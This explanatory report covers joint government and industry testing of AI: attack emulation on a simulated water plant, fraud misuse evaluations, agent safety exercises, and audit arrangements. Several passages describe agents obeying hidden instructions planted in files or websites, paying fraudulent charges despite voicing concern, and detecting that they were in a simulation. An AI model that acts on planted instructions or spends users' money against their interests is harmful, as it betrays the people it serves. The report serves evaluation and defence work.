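In summer 2025, researchers at the US Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce cyberattacks on a simulated water treatment plant. They were practising adversary emulation, a form of red-teaming in which defenders copy a known attacker or attack to see whether their protections would stop it.

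Defenders usually learn about an attack from a written description, and somebody has to rebuild the attack before they can run it against their own systems. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) estimates that doing this by hand takes weeks of work and costs tens of thousands of dollars. A company that has spent that much has little incentive to share the rebuilt attack with others who might face the same threat.

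Three organisations contributed to the project:

- Anthropic provided access to Claude.
- PNNL provided the researchers, the funding and ALOHA, a software agent that it built around Claude.
- CISA provided the simulated plant, which PNNL runs on its behalf.

Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* says that neither the company nor PNNL could have done the work alone. An AI company has no water plant to attack, even a simulated one. Neither Anthropic nor PNNL names a water utility that took part, so this was a joint test by a developer and the government on behalf of operators rather than with them.

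ALOHA works as follows:

1. A defender describes the attack in plain English.
2. ALOHA turns the description into a sequence of actions, using tools that the researchers prepared.
3. It runs the sequence against the target in an isolated, offline environment.
4. The defenders improve their protections, and ALOHA attacks again to see whether the changes worked.

ALOHA also corrects many of its own errors. In one run a prepared tool failed, and Claude found a substitute without being told to. This ability to adapt saves the researchers time, but it is also a reason to keep the environment offline.

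### How much time ALOHA saved

PNNL estimated that ALOHA took three hours to rebuild an attack of more than 100 steps, compared with weeks by hand. PNNL's announcement describes the three hours as the time needed to defend against the attack, whereas Anthropic describes them as the time needed to reconstruct it. Anthropic's wording fits better because both organisations compare the three hours with the time reconstruction normally takes.

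The difference matters because reconstruction is only the first stage. If it takes three weeks by hand and engineers then need two weeks to install new protections, cutting reconstruction to three hours would shorten the whole job from five weeks to just over two. That is about 2.5 times as fast, which is useful but much less than the headline speedup. British banks have run into the same limit, since their models find flaws faster than engineers can repair them. ALOHA probably helps most when defenders need to repeat an attack after every change.

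In an interview with AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, a member of the project said that ALOHA needed about an hour to rebuild one attacker's methods from a document, a job that had taken a person 20 to 30 days. All the estimates of time saved come from the people who built the tool. Neither PNNL nor Anthropic describes a trial in which human experts rebuilt the same attack under the same conditions, and neither says how many of ALOHA's runs failed. A saving of weeks is still plausible, because much of the work consists of small, repetitive steps that software performs far faster than people.

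### Limits of the simulation

The researchers told Claude which attack to copy and gave it tools for the job, so the test did not show whether Claude could devise an attack on a water plant. AISI's ranges, including the simulated industrial control system Cooling Tower, have since provided stronger evidence of what models can do unaided.

The simulation also represents only one plant. A real utility may have a different mix of controllers, undocumented repairs and connections that its own staff have forgotten. PNNL says an important next step is to try ALOHA on other types of system. It already has some candidates, including a simulated hydroelectric dam and a simulated seaport from the same set as its *Water Treatment System Platform*.

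Neither PNNL nor Anthropic reported which protections the researchers added or whether the attack failed afterwards. Those results would matter most to a water company. Publishing the number of attacks that succeeded before and after the protections were added would show operators how much they helped, without explaining any attack.

ALOHA turns a written description into a working attack, so it would also help criminals. PNNL argues that attackers already have advanced AI and that defenders who go without it fall behind. That is a good argument for building ALOHA, but not for giving it to everyone. Marina Favaro, Anthropic's national security policy lead, says that what the company learns from the partnership feeds into its safety work.

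### CISA's AI exercises of 2024

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imaginary emergency and explain what they would do at each stage. CISA held its first one on AI in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from companies and from American and foreign governments took part for four hours, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA named OpenAI, Nvidia and several companies that specialise in protecting AI systems among the participants.

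CISA did not reveal the exercise scenario at the time but later published it. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes exercises on cyber incidents involving systems that use AI. An example would be an intruder tampering with the model a power company uses to forecast demand. CISA wanted to find out how companies would respond to an incident with several stages, what they could tell each other and the government, and where their plans fell short. The exercises did not measure any model's capabilities.

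Scale AI hosted the second exercise, where CISA tested a draft playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. The participants included infrastructure operators that were building AI into their operations. CISA published the final playbook in January 2025, explaining how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and weaknesses to the agency and what it may do with the reports.

### Staff cuts and expiring legal protection

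The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the CISA unit that ran the exercises, lost most of its support staff after the playbook came out. It went from more than 100 contractors supplied by one firm to 10 when their contract expired in July 2025, a person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. CISA as a whole lost more than a third of its workforce in the first year of Trump's second term, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026).

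CISA promised to update the playbook regularly. It has since archived the announcement with this promise, and it is unclear whether it has published any updates. The agency's new strategic plan mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*).

Operators also lost their main forum for confidential talks with the government in March 2025, when the administration ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. Smart Cities Dive reports that the abrupt decision frustrated and alarmed operators. The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, arrived more than a year later. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) describes four types of council that operators and officials can set up under ANCHOR-CI. One type brings several sectors together to work on emerging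 threats, and would suit an exercise on AI. CyberScoop reports that key meetings are exempt from public transparency laws. The exemption should help operators speak frankly about weaknesses, but it will also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the councils achieve anything.

Legal protection for sharing is less secure. A 2015 law protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, but a stopgap measure extends it only until 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He insists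 that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. If the protection lapses, companies could still follow the playbook, but their lawyers would have more reason to advise against it.

CISA has also been absent from public discussions of the White House's AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the group could stumble without the agency when it tries to work with infrastructure operators. In May 2026 some companies launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis, according to *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026). An alliance can run exercises without waiting for the government, but it cannot supply secret intelligence about attackers or grant legal protection.

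### Testing AI for the power grid

The Energy Department has taken on much of this work in the electricity sector. An official of the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, told S&P Global that in 2026, as more capable models approached release, administration officials also urged utility executives and AI developers to talk to each other.

The Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed in April 2026. The testbed evaluates AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management (Department of Energy, 2026). Three months later they extended it with Stormbreaker, which tests language models and AI agents in simulated power systems and operational technology. Idaho National Laboratory had begun a related programme in August 2025 to find the risks of grid management systems that use AI (Huffman,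 2025).

Stormbreaker allows dynamic testing, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). In a dynamic test, a model usually acts on a system and then has to deal with the consequences, whereas a fixed set of questions only checks its answers. For example, three identical power lines might share a load of 300 megawatts, each with a limit of 140. If an agent switches off one line to protect it from a fault, the other two have to carry 150 megawatts each, which is over their limit. The agent's decision might look sensible on a written test, but a simulated grid would show the resulting overload.

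This kind of failure can happen without an attacker, so Stormbreaker can address a danger that hacking tests miss. In announcing the testbed, the department did not say that any particular utility had changed its plans because of a result. Until utilities report such changes, Stormbreaker provides more evidence that the government can test AI for the grid than that the tests have made the grid safer.

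### What each kind of exercise can reveal

A discussion exercise is cheap and can include organisations that would never connect their computers to a test. It reveals confusion about who should warn whom, who may shut down a service and what the law allows companies to share. But its organisers decide how far the attack has got, and participants only say what they would do. A simulated plant tests the technical part of the scenario.

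| Question | Discussion exercise | Simulated plant |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attack disrupt the equipment? | The organisers assume the answer | Yes or no, for the equipment in the simulation |
| Does a new protection work? | Participants can only give an opinion | Testers can repeat the attack and see |
| Do organisations know whom to warn? | Participants can find out directly | Only if those organisations take part |
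| Can staff keep the service running? | Participants describe their plans | Only if staff operate the simulation |

Some exercises combine the two. In Liberty Eclipse, which the Energy Department sponsors, staff from power companies defend against simulated attacks on systems that closely resemble their own, according to Idaho National Laboratory. The exercise grew out of a 2018 military research project on restoring the grid after a cyberattack. Participants see the consequences of their choices in real time, the American Public Power Association reports, so a team that says it would isolate a damaged system has to do it.

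GridEx, a North American exercise on cyber and physical attacks, reaches more organisations. It includes a discussion among executives and a separate part that participants join from different locations. Its organisers published lessons from the November 2025 exercise in March 2026, according to the American Public Power Association, so companies that did not take part can also learn from it.

An AI agent such as ALOHA could play the attacker in an exercise like Liberty Eclipse, where staff would have to respond at machine speed. The results could make discussion exercises more realistic. For example, if the agent needed three hours to disrupt a simulated plant, officials and executives could rehearse the decisions they would have to make in that time. CISA is well placed to connect the two kinds of exercise because it owns the simulated water plant and has run the discussions, but it would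 need enough staff.

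## Joint tests of fraud risk

Fraud raises three separate questions, and each needs its own kind of test. AISI's cyber ranges and the Energy Department's simulated grids reveal little about fraud.

| Question | Test that can answer it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Will a model help a fraudster? | Testers ask the model for help with a crime and grade its answers | Whether the answers would deceive anyone |
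| Does the model's help deceive more people? | Researchers send volunteers scam messages written by AI and by people, and compare the responses | Whether victims would go on to lose money |
| Can a fraudster trick an AI agent that is acting for a customer? | The agent handles simulated purchases, payments or messages, some of which contain traps | How often agents meet such traps in real life |

A model that refuses every criminal request may still pay a fraudulent bill on its user's behalf.

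### Whether a model will help a fraudster

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) tests how much models help with romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. The researchers wrote the prompts with law enforcement and policy experts. Each series of 12 prompts followed a crime from planning to expansion. The researchers ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 models, and another model graded how usable each answer was, from 1 (a refusal) to 6 (a tool that could carry out the task almost alone).

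In 88.5% of cases the model scored 1 or 2, meaning it refused or gave only generic information. In 5.6% of cases it scored 4 or more, meaning a criminal could have used the answer immediately. Two open-weight models that someone had retrained to remove their safeguards scored 4 or more in 22.5% of cases. Models also gave more help when the testers disguised the purpose of their requests.

AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* concludes that safeguards matter more than ability, because larger and newer models did not give criminals more help. This fairly describes models as companies sell them, but the test could not show what a highly capable model would do without safeguards, because both retrained models were small and the more capable models kept their safeguards. AISI avoids this problem in its hacking tests by switching the safeguards off.

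AISI also attributes almost all of the most usable answers to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The two retrained models made up about 6% of the versions and settings tested. If each version answered equally often, they produced about a quarter of the most usable answers, and models that still had their developers' safeguards produced the rest.

The result is also narrow. The researchers tested only text, although much reported AI fraud involves fake images and video. The newest models they tested were from 2025. Experts estimated what a criminal could find by searching the web, but nobody measured it.

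### Whether AI-written scams deceive more people

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, sent tailored scam emails to 101 volunteers and counted how many clicked on a link. The volunteers had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails for a study, and the researchers told them only afterwards that the emails imitated scams.

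| Who wrote the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control group: ordinary scam email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The AI emails clearly did better than the ordinary ones, but the ordinary emails were not tailored to the recipient, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of tailoring. The comparison with human experts is fairer, but the study was too small to make it precise. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for AI could have been more than 25 percentage points above or below the experts' rate. The researchers recruited mostly around universities, and the volunteers were expecting emails, so ordinary recipients might click less often. The researchers also used models from 2024.

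Even if AI is no more persuasive than an expert, it is much cheaper. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a tailored message costs $10 of a person's time and that one message in 500 brings in $2,000. Each message then brings in $4 on average, so the criminal loses $6. If a model can write an equally convincing message for 10 cents, the criminal makes $3.90. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make large email campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

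A larger study of telephone scams supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls, some with AI voices and some with human ones. Overall compliance was 16.5%, but this figure comes from survey answers, which are weaker evidence than clicks because people may misjudge what they would do. The researchers concluded that the main danger at present is cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion. They estimated that scam calls made by people lose money at American wages, while several AI models would make them profitable.

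One small experiment suggests that AI may also be more persuasive than humans over time. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 volunteers exchanged messages for a week with two partners, without knowing that one of them was an AI. At the end, 46% (about ten people) installed a harmless app that the AI recommended, compared with 18% (about four) for the human partner. The two apps were different, which may explain part of the gap.

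The same researchers interviewed people who had worked inside romance scam operations. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate messages, improve their wording and draft replies. This helps explain why AISI found that models gave criminals little help even though criminals were using them every day. A request to translate a friendly message looks innocent, so a test built around openly criminal tasks will not include it.

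### The international exercise on AI agents

In July 2025, nine members of a network of government AI institutes tested how safely AI agents behave. They came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States helped run the network's first exercise in 2024 but did not join this one, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaked information, and AISI led those on hacking.

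*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the participants' own report, describes 156 tasks, about half of them on fraud. Most came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. The institutes translated everything from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not send real money or messages.

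Each task belonged to one of three types, with its own rules for passing.

| Type of task | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | The agent refuses | It does all or part of the task |
| The user asks for something harmless, but a file or website contains a hidden malicious instruction | The agent does not carry out the hidden instruction | It carries out any part of the instruction, or refuses the user's request |
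| The user asks for something harmless but leaves out a detail or overlooks a risk (information leaks only) | The agent finishes safely or asks a question | It refuses, leaks information or cannot do the task |

The harmful requests test whether an agent will help a fraudster, while the hidden instructions test whether a fraudster can make an honest user's agent act against that user.

The institutes tested two agents, which the report does not name. Model A, a larger closed model, passed about 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, averaged about 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. The pass rate for fraud was about 35% across both models, much the same as for leaks. In the network's previous exercise, which used conversations instead of agents, the best pass rates reached about 99%.

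An agent could fail a task by refusing a reasonable request or using a tool wrongly, as well as by doing something harmful, so Model B's 77% failure rate does not mean it did something harmful in 77% of tasks. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. France's team therefore recommended reporting each type of task separately. In Hindi, for example, the gap between the models was much wider on tasks with hidden instructions, where Model A passed 61% and Model B passed 11%, than overall, where they passed 48% and 26%.

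A model can also appear safe because it lacks the skill to finish a harmful task. Canada's team found that both models often completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi, because they struggled with the translated tools. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved. A bank that tested an agent in one language could therefore be wrong about how it would behave with customers who use another.

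### Disagreements between human and automated graders

Human graders and two other models, C and D, marked every result. Model C disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model D on 23% to 41%. In one case an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and Models C and D both classified the request as harmless. They also sometimes passed an agent that began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which the human graders counted as a failure.

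The automated graders were usually too lenient, although on Mandarin Chinese tasks both were stricter than human graders. Leniency can greatly inflate the reported pass rate. For example, if human graders pass an agent on 23% of tasks, and an automated grader disagrees with them on 30% of all tasks, always in the agent's favour, the reported rate becomes 53%.

Fraud was easier to grade than leaks in the two languages whose teams compared them. In French, Model C's grades differed from the human graders' on 10% of the fraud tasks and 20% of the leakage tasks. The human graders also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to their doctor. Automated grading is useful for sorting thousands of results, but people need to check a sample in every language before anyone relies on the score.

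Seah and colleagues present the exercise mainly as a way to improve test methods, which is sensible given its limits. Each agent attempted each task only once per language, and some agents detected that they were in a simulation. The models are also anonymous, so a bank or customer cannot use the results to choose between products.

The institutes of Singapore and South Korea have since continued the work on leaks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes their joint test of agents on 12 routine office and web tasks. The network has done no comparable follow-up to the fraud half, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no later exercise published by the network.

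### Agents that spend their users' money

*ScamWorld* (2026), an independent study, tested newer web-browsing agents on simulated online fraud. After expressing concern about a site, the agents still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 cases involving a payment (23%), but in only 3 of 360 involving passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet. When they went ahead, they usually cited the user's request as justification. Some, for example, treated a spending limit as permission to pay an unexpected fee.

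The agents seem to have learned to protect secrets much better than money. A payment company could reduce the danger without changing the model, by requiring the agent to get the user's approval before it pays a new recipient or an unexpected charge. Users would lose some of the convenience they wanted from the agent.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Nine of the models fell for a seller's trap at least once. Most of the successful traps were repeat charges and charges above the seller's listed prices, which are closer to overcharging than to theft. Three models passed 79 of the 80 tasks, but a company that makes millions of payments would still need a way to refund the failures.

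Governments and developers have worked together on the weakness behind many such scams, an agent's tendency to obey instructions hidden in what it reads. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest involving CAISI, AISI, several frontier developers and the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave CAISI and AISI the full set. The contest tested agent security in general, but fraud testers could share data the same way.

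### Bank data in Singapore

In May 2026 MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, announced a trial that combines past transactions from five banks to train and test models that detect scams. The government's technology agency and the police are also taking part, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Collaborates With Banking Industry To Harness Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The trial is separate from the taskforce MAS and ABS set up to deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks.

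Combining the data helps because criminals spread their activity across banks. If one account receives two suspicious payments from customers at each of five banks, each bank sees only two, but together they can see all ten. To protect customers, the banks hash the account numbers, which means turning each one into a code that is hard to reverse. If all five banks use the same hashing process, the same account gets the same code at each bank, so a model can link the account's payments across banks without access to its number.

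Hashing alone is weak protection for account numbers, because there are few enough possible numbers that someone could hash them all and look for matches. The other safeguards therefore matter. MAS limits access to authorised staff in a monitored environment and will delete all the data when the trial ends.

It is unclear how well the models have performed. Old transactions can show how many known scams a model would have caught and how many honest payments it would have stopped, but not how criminals would adapt. They also leave out victims who never reported a loss. MAS may add more data and uses if the trial succeeds.

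### Supervised trials in Britain

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs two programmes in which financial firms test AI with its support. In AI Live Testing, firms test AI applications before wider use, with help from the FCA and Advai, a company that evaluates AI systems. The second group of firms has eight members, including Barclays and UBS. Their projects include payments by AI agents and the detection of money laundering (FCA, 2026). The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027.

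The other programme, the Supercharged Sandbox, provides a controlled environment for earlier-stage experiments. The FCA reports that Anthropic is supplying Claude to the sandbox's second group of 21 organisations, some of which are working on fraud detection and safer payments by agents. A regulator, a frontier developer and financial firms are therefore working together on fraud, but Anthropic is supplying Claude to help the firms develop their products.

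The British and Singaporean trials test defences. Even if a bank's detector caught 95% of known scams, that result would not show whether Claude or GPT-6 could help a criminal invent a new one. The trials of agent payments could provide evidence on whether fraudsters can trick a customer's agent, but only if the firms include dishonest sellers and hidden instructions. The FCA's announcements do not mention such tests.

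Detectors may still reduce losses more than tests of frontier models would, because a bank can stop a payment regardless of which model the criminal used, if any. Model tests could give an earlier warning by showing that a new kind of scam has become cheap to run before it appears in the banks' records.

### Fraud in Executive Order 14409

The White House's Executive Order 14409 reviews frontier models only for hacking ability and addresses fraud through prosecution instead. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing three criminal laws covering identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud (fraud by telephone, internet or other electronic means).

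This priority covers only people who use AI to access or damage a computer illegally, or to commit another crime during such a break-in. It includes someone who steals customer records from a bank's computers and uses AI to exploit them. Using AI to charm a victim into sending money is probably wire fraud, but without a break-in it is not a priority under Section 4. Prosecutors can still bring such cases under ordinary law.

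A government could measure whether the next model makes fraud easier without restricting anyone's release. Prosecution doesn't provide that measurement. It also begins after the victim has lost money, and it requires investigators to find a culprit who may live abroad. There is still a reasonable case for treating fraud differently from hacking. A scam usually harms one person at a time, banks can sometimes recover the money, and the skills involved, such as writing warmly and translating well, are ones that ordinary users want. If a government held back every persuasive model, it would hold back nearly all models.

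### Why fraud testing lags behind

Hacking is easier to score than fraud because a program can check whether a model has taken control of a simulated network, and AISI can repeat the test overnight. A scam works only if it deceives a person, so a realistic test needs volunteers, ethical approval and usually some deception. Researchers would need more than 1,000 people in each group, about ten times as many as Heiding and colleagues had in their whole email study, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 54% to 60%. Developers would probably have released several new models before such a study finished.

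Fraud is also hard to observe outside the laboratory. Criminals hide it, and reports often do not identify the model the criminals used, as AISI points out. The evidence is also scattered. A bank sees the payment but seldom the conversation that led to it. The victim has the messages but cannot tell what wrote them. The developer may have a record of the model writing them but does not know that anyone lost money.

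Institutional priorities have widened the gap. Neither CAISI's tests nor the NSA's benchmark focuses on fraud. Banks are used to working with police and regulators on fraud and have had less reason to approach model developers.

### What shared data would change

Confirmed cases from banks and police would make the tests more realistic. The 2025 exercise relied largely on public benchmarks, some of which the institutes had to adapt from tests for chatbots. With recent cases, testers could choose tasks according to how much money victims lose to each type of fraud, and include the routine tasks, such as translation, that scam workers say they most often use AI for. Mai and colleagues already offer their prompts and grading rules to verified researchers, who could use them to test current models.

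Shared data could also link a model to actual losses. Victims could give the police the messages they received, and developers could search their records for the same text and report only the number of matches. If developers found matches for 200 of 10,000 confirmed scams, governments would know that the developers' models had played a part in at least 2% of those cases. The true share would be higher, because criminals edit what a model writes.

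The privacy arrangements could follow Singapore's trial, which used coded identifiers, restricted access to the data and deleted it at the end. The approach would not transfer perfectly, because an account number is the same at every bank, but a criminal's conversation with a chatbot may contain nothing that also appears in a bank's records. Developers would also need legal permission to search private conversations for this purpose, and many innocent users would object.

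No such arrangement would cover criminals who run open-weight models on their own computers, because no company keeps records of that use. For those models, testers would have to rely on experiments with the model, and banks would have to rely on spotting fraudulent payments.

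## Outside assessors, company auditors and legal powers to test

A tester is independent if it can report an unwelcome finding without losing something it needs. Few testers of frontier models can do this. CAISI and AISI need developers to keep giving them access to unreleased models, and a developer might withhold the next one after a harsh report. Concern about future access also affected some of the wording in the independent report on the Hugging Face intrusion.

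The NSA depends less on goodwill, but under Executive Order 14409 its director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models are above it. The benchmark is classified and the framework around it is unpublished, so outsiders are unlikely to notice a mistake in either.

A government tester may also depend on politicians. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and to Sean Cairncross, one of the officials said to have told CAISI to pause its public reports in June. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

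### Research centres as outside assessors

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes separating the NSA's two roles by having the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Universities and non-profit organisations run these centres, which do long-term research for the government under contract. Liu's examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

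The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience of both AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud computing services, in which an outside assessor examines the product and officials decide whether to accept it.

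Liu concedes that another stage would take time and money but thinks this is manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department. The computing would be cheap, since AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest network cost about $2,000 in total. Skilled people are scarcer, as specialists took five months to build that network, and a centre would have to move specialists off other defence work or hire more.

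The delay depends on what the centres check. Liu describes them as assessors of the evaluation standards, but also as a stage between the developers and the agencies, which is a different job. If a centre had to check every model after the NSA, the two would have to share the 30 days the order allows. An equal split would give each about 11 working days, and Charnock and colleagues consider even three weeks too short for most testers to design new tests. Testing at the same time would avoid splitting the 30 days, but two organisations would then hold a version of the model without safeguards. A centre that checked only the benchmark could finish before any model arrived, so it would cause no delay.

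The harder objection is that the centres depend on the government. Liu counts their working relationships with the agencies that run the benchmarking as an advantage. But the NSA sponsors one of the four centres Liu names, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, so that centre would be checking the work of the agency that pays for it. The Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors, is also in a legal fight with Anthropic and has banned its products, so Anthropic might doubt that an assessor chosen by the department would treat it fairly.

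Dependence matters even if everyone is honest, because people who share tools and assumptions tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the NSA and a centre would each wrongly clear one dangerous model in ten. If their errors were unrelated, both would clear the same dangerous model only one time in 100. If the centre reused the NSA's tasks and token budget, they would usually make the same errors, and the rate would stay close to one in ten. The centre would therefore need to write some of its own tests.

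Liu's proposal is better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure. An agency could ignore the centre's advice, and the public would not know. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the agency to explain any disagreement in writing to its oversight committees, which can receive classified material.

Liu's other recommendation is that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for which trusted partners get early access to a covered model. The criteria would be based on an organisation's function. A water utility could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant would have a basis for appeal. This would address much of Conner's worry about favouritism with little risk to security, because the criteria would not reveal how the NSA tests models. However, criteria that required a round-the-clock security team, for example, would exclude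 many of the small utilities that most need help.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, for which SpaceX now appears on the White House's list. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but is not among the six. The Accord asks each company for four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

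1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and models that get into systems they were not meant to enter.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

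The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also summarizes its terms as "police yourselves". *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) reports that the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

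The Accord set no dates. The White House published deadlines after a meeting with the companies on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
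| Publish a plan and schedule for building technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors may start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. They also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out, so a board committee could review its company's compliance in January without an audit report. The last commitment is weakly worded too, since the companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

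The standards are internal, which suggests that each company will write its own. Under the Accord, the auditor then says whether the controls are working as the company intended, and a weak control can pass that check. For example, if a company's rule is to read a random 1% of its test transcripts, an auditor could truthfully confirm that staff had done so. But if Anthropic had used that method for its first search, it would have had only about a 3% chance of finding any of the three intrusions it found by searching all the transcripts. Auditors would be much more useful if they were also allowed to judge whether the standard is good enough.

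### Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor

Under the Accord, the company hires the auditor and presumably pays it. No published term stops the company from replacing an auditor whose report it dislikes. An auditor that earned $5 million a year from a developer and hoped to keep the contract for five years would have $25 million at stake when deciding how strongly to word a finding.

Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of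 their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. An AI audit requires much more judgement than a pollution reading, which probably gives an auditor who depends on the company more room to be lenient.

American company law offers a less drastic model. Since 2002 it has required the independent audit committee of a listed company's board, not its managers, to appoint, pay and oversee the financial auditor. The Accord already provides for an independent committee that receives the AI auditor's reports. The third layer would be stronger, without a new institution, if that committee alone could hire and dismiss the auditor and the company had to announce any dismissal and the reason for it.

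Unlike AI auditors, financial auditors also have a regulator that inspects their work. ABC News reported that the administration had not said by November how it would monitor whether companies carried out the Accord. The voluntary commitments that seven companies made to President Biden in 2023 had a similar gap. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) committed them to internal and external red-teaming, but O'Brien and Miller reported that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The Accord improves on this by naming the board committee and, since December, setting dates that outsiders can check.

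### Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a law requiring qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

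In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders such as METR's staff who have lasting access to a company much like that of its employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and has since begun working with such evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that combines risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of development. The limits include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may be used to help build the next one.

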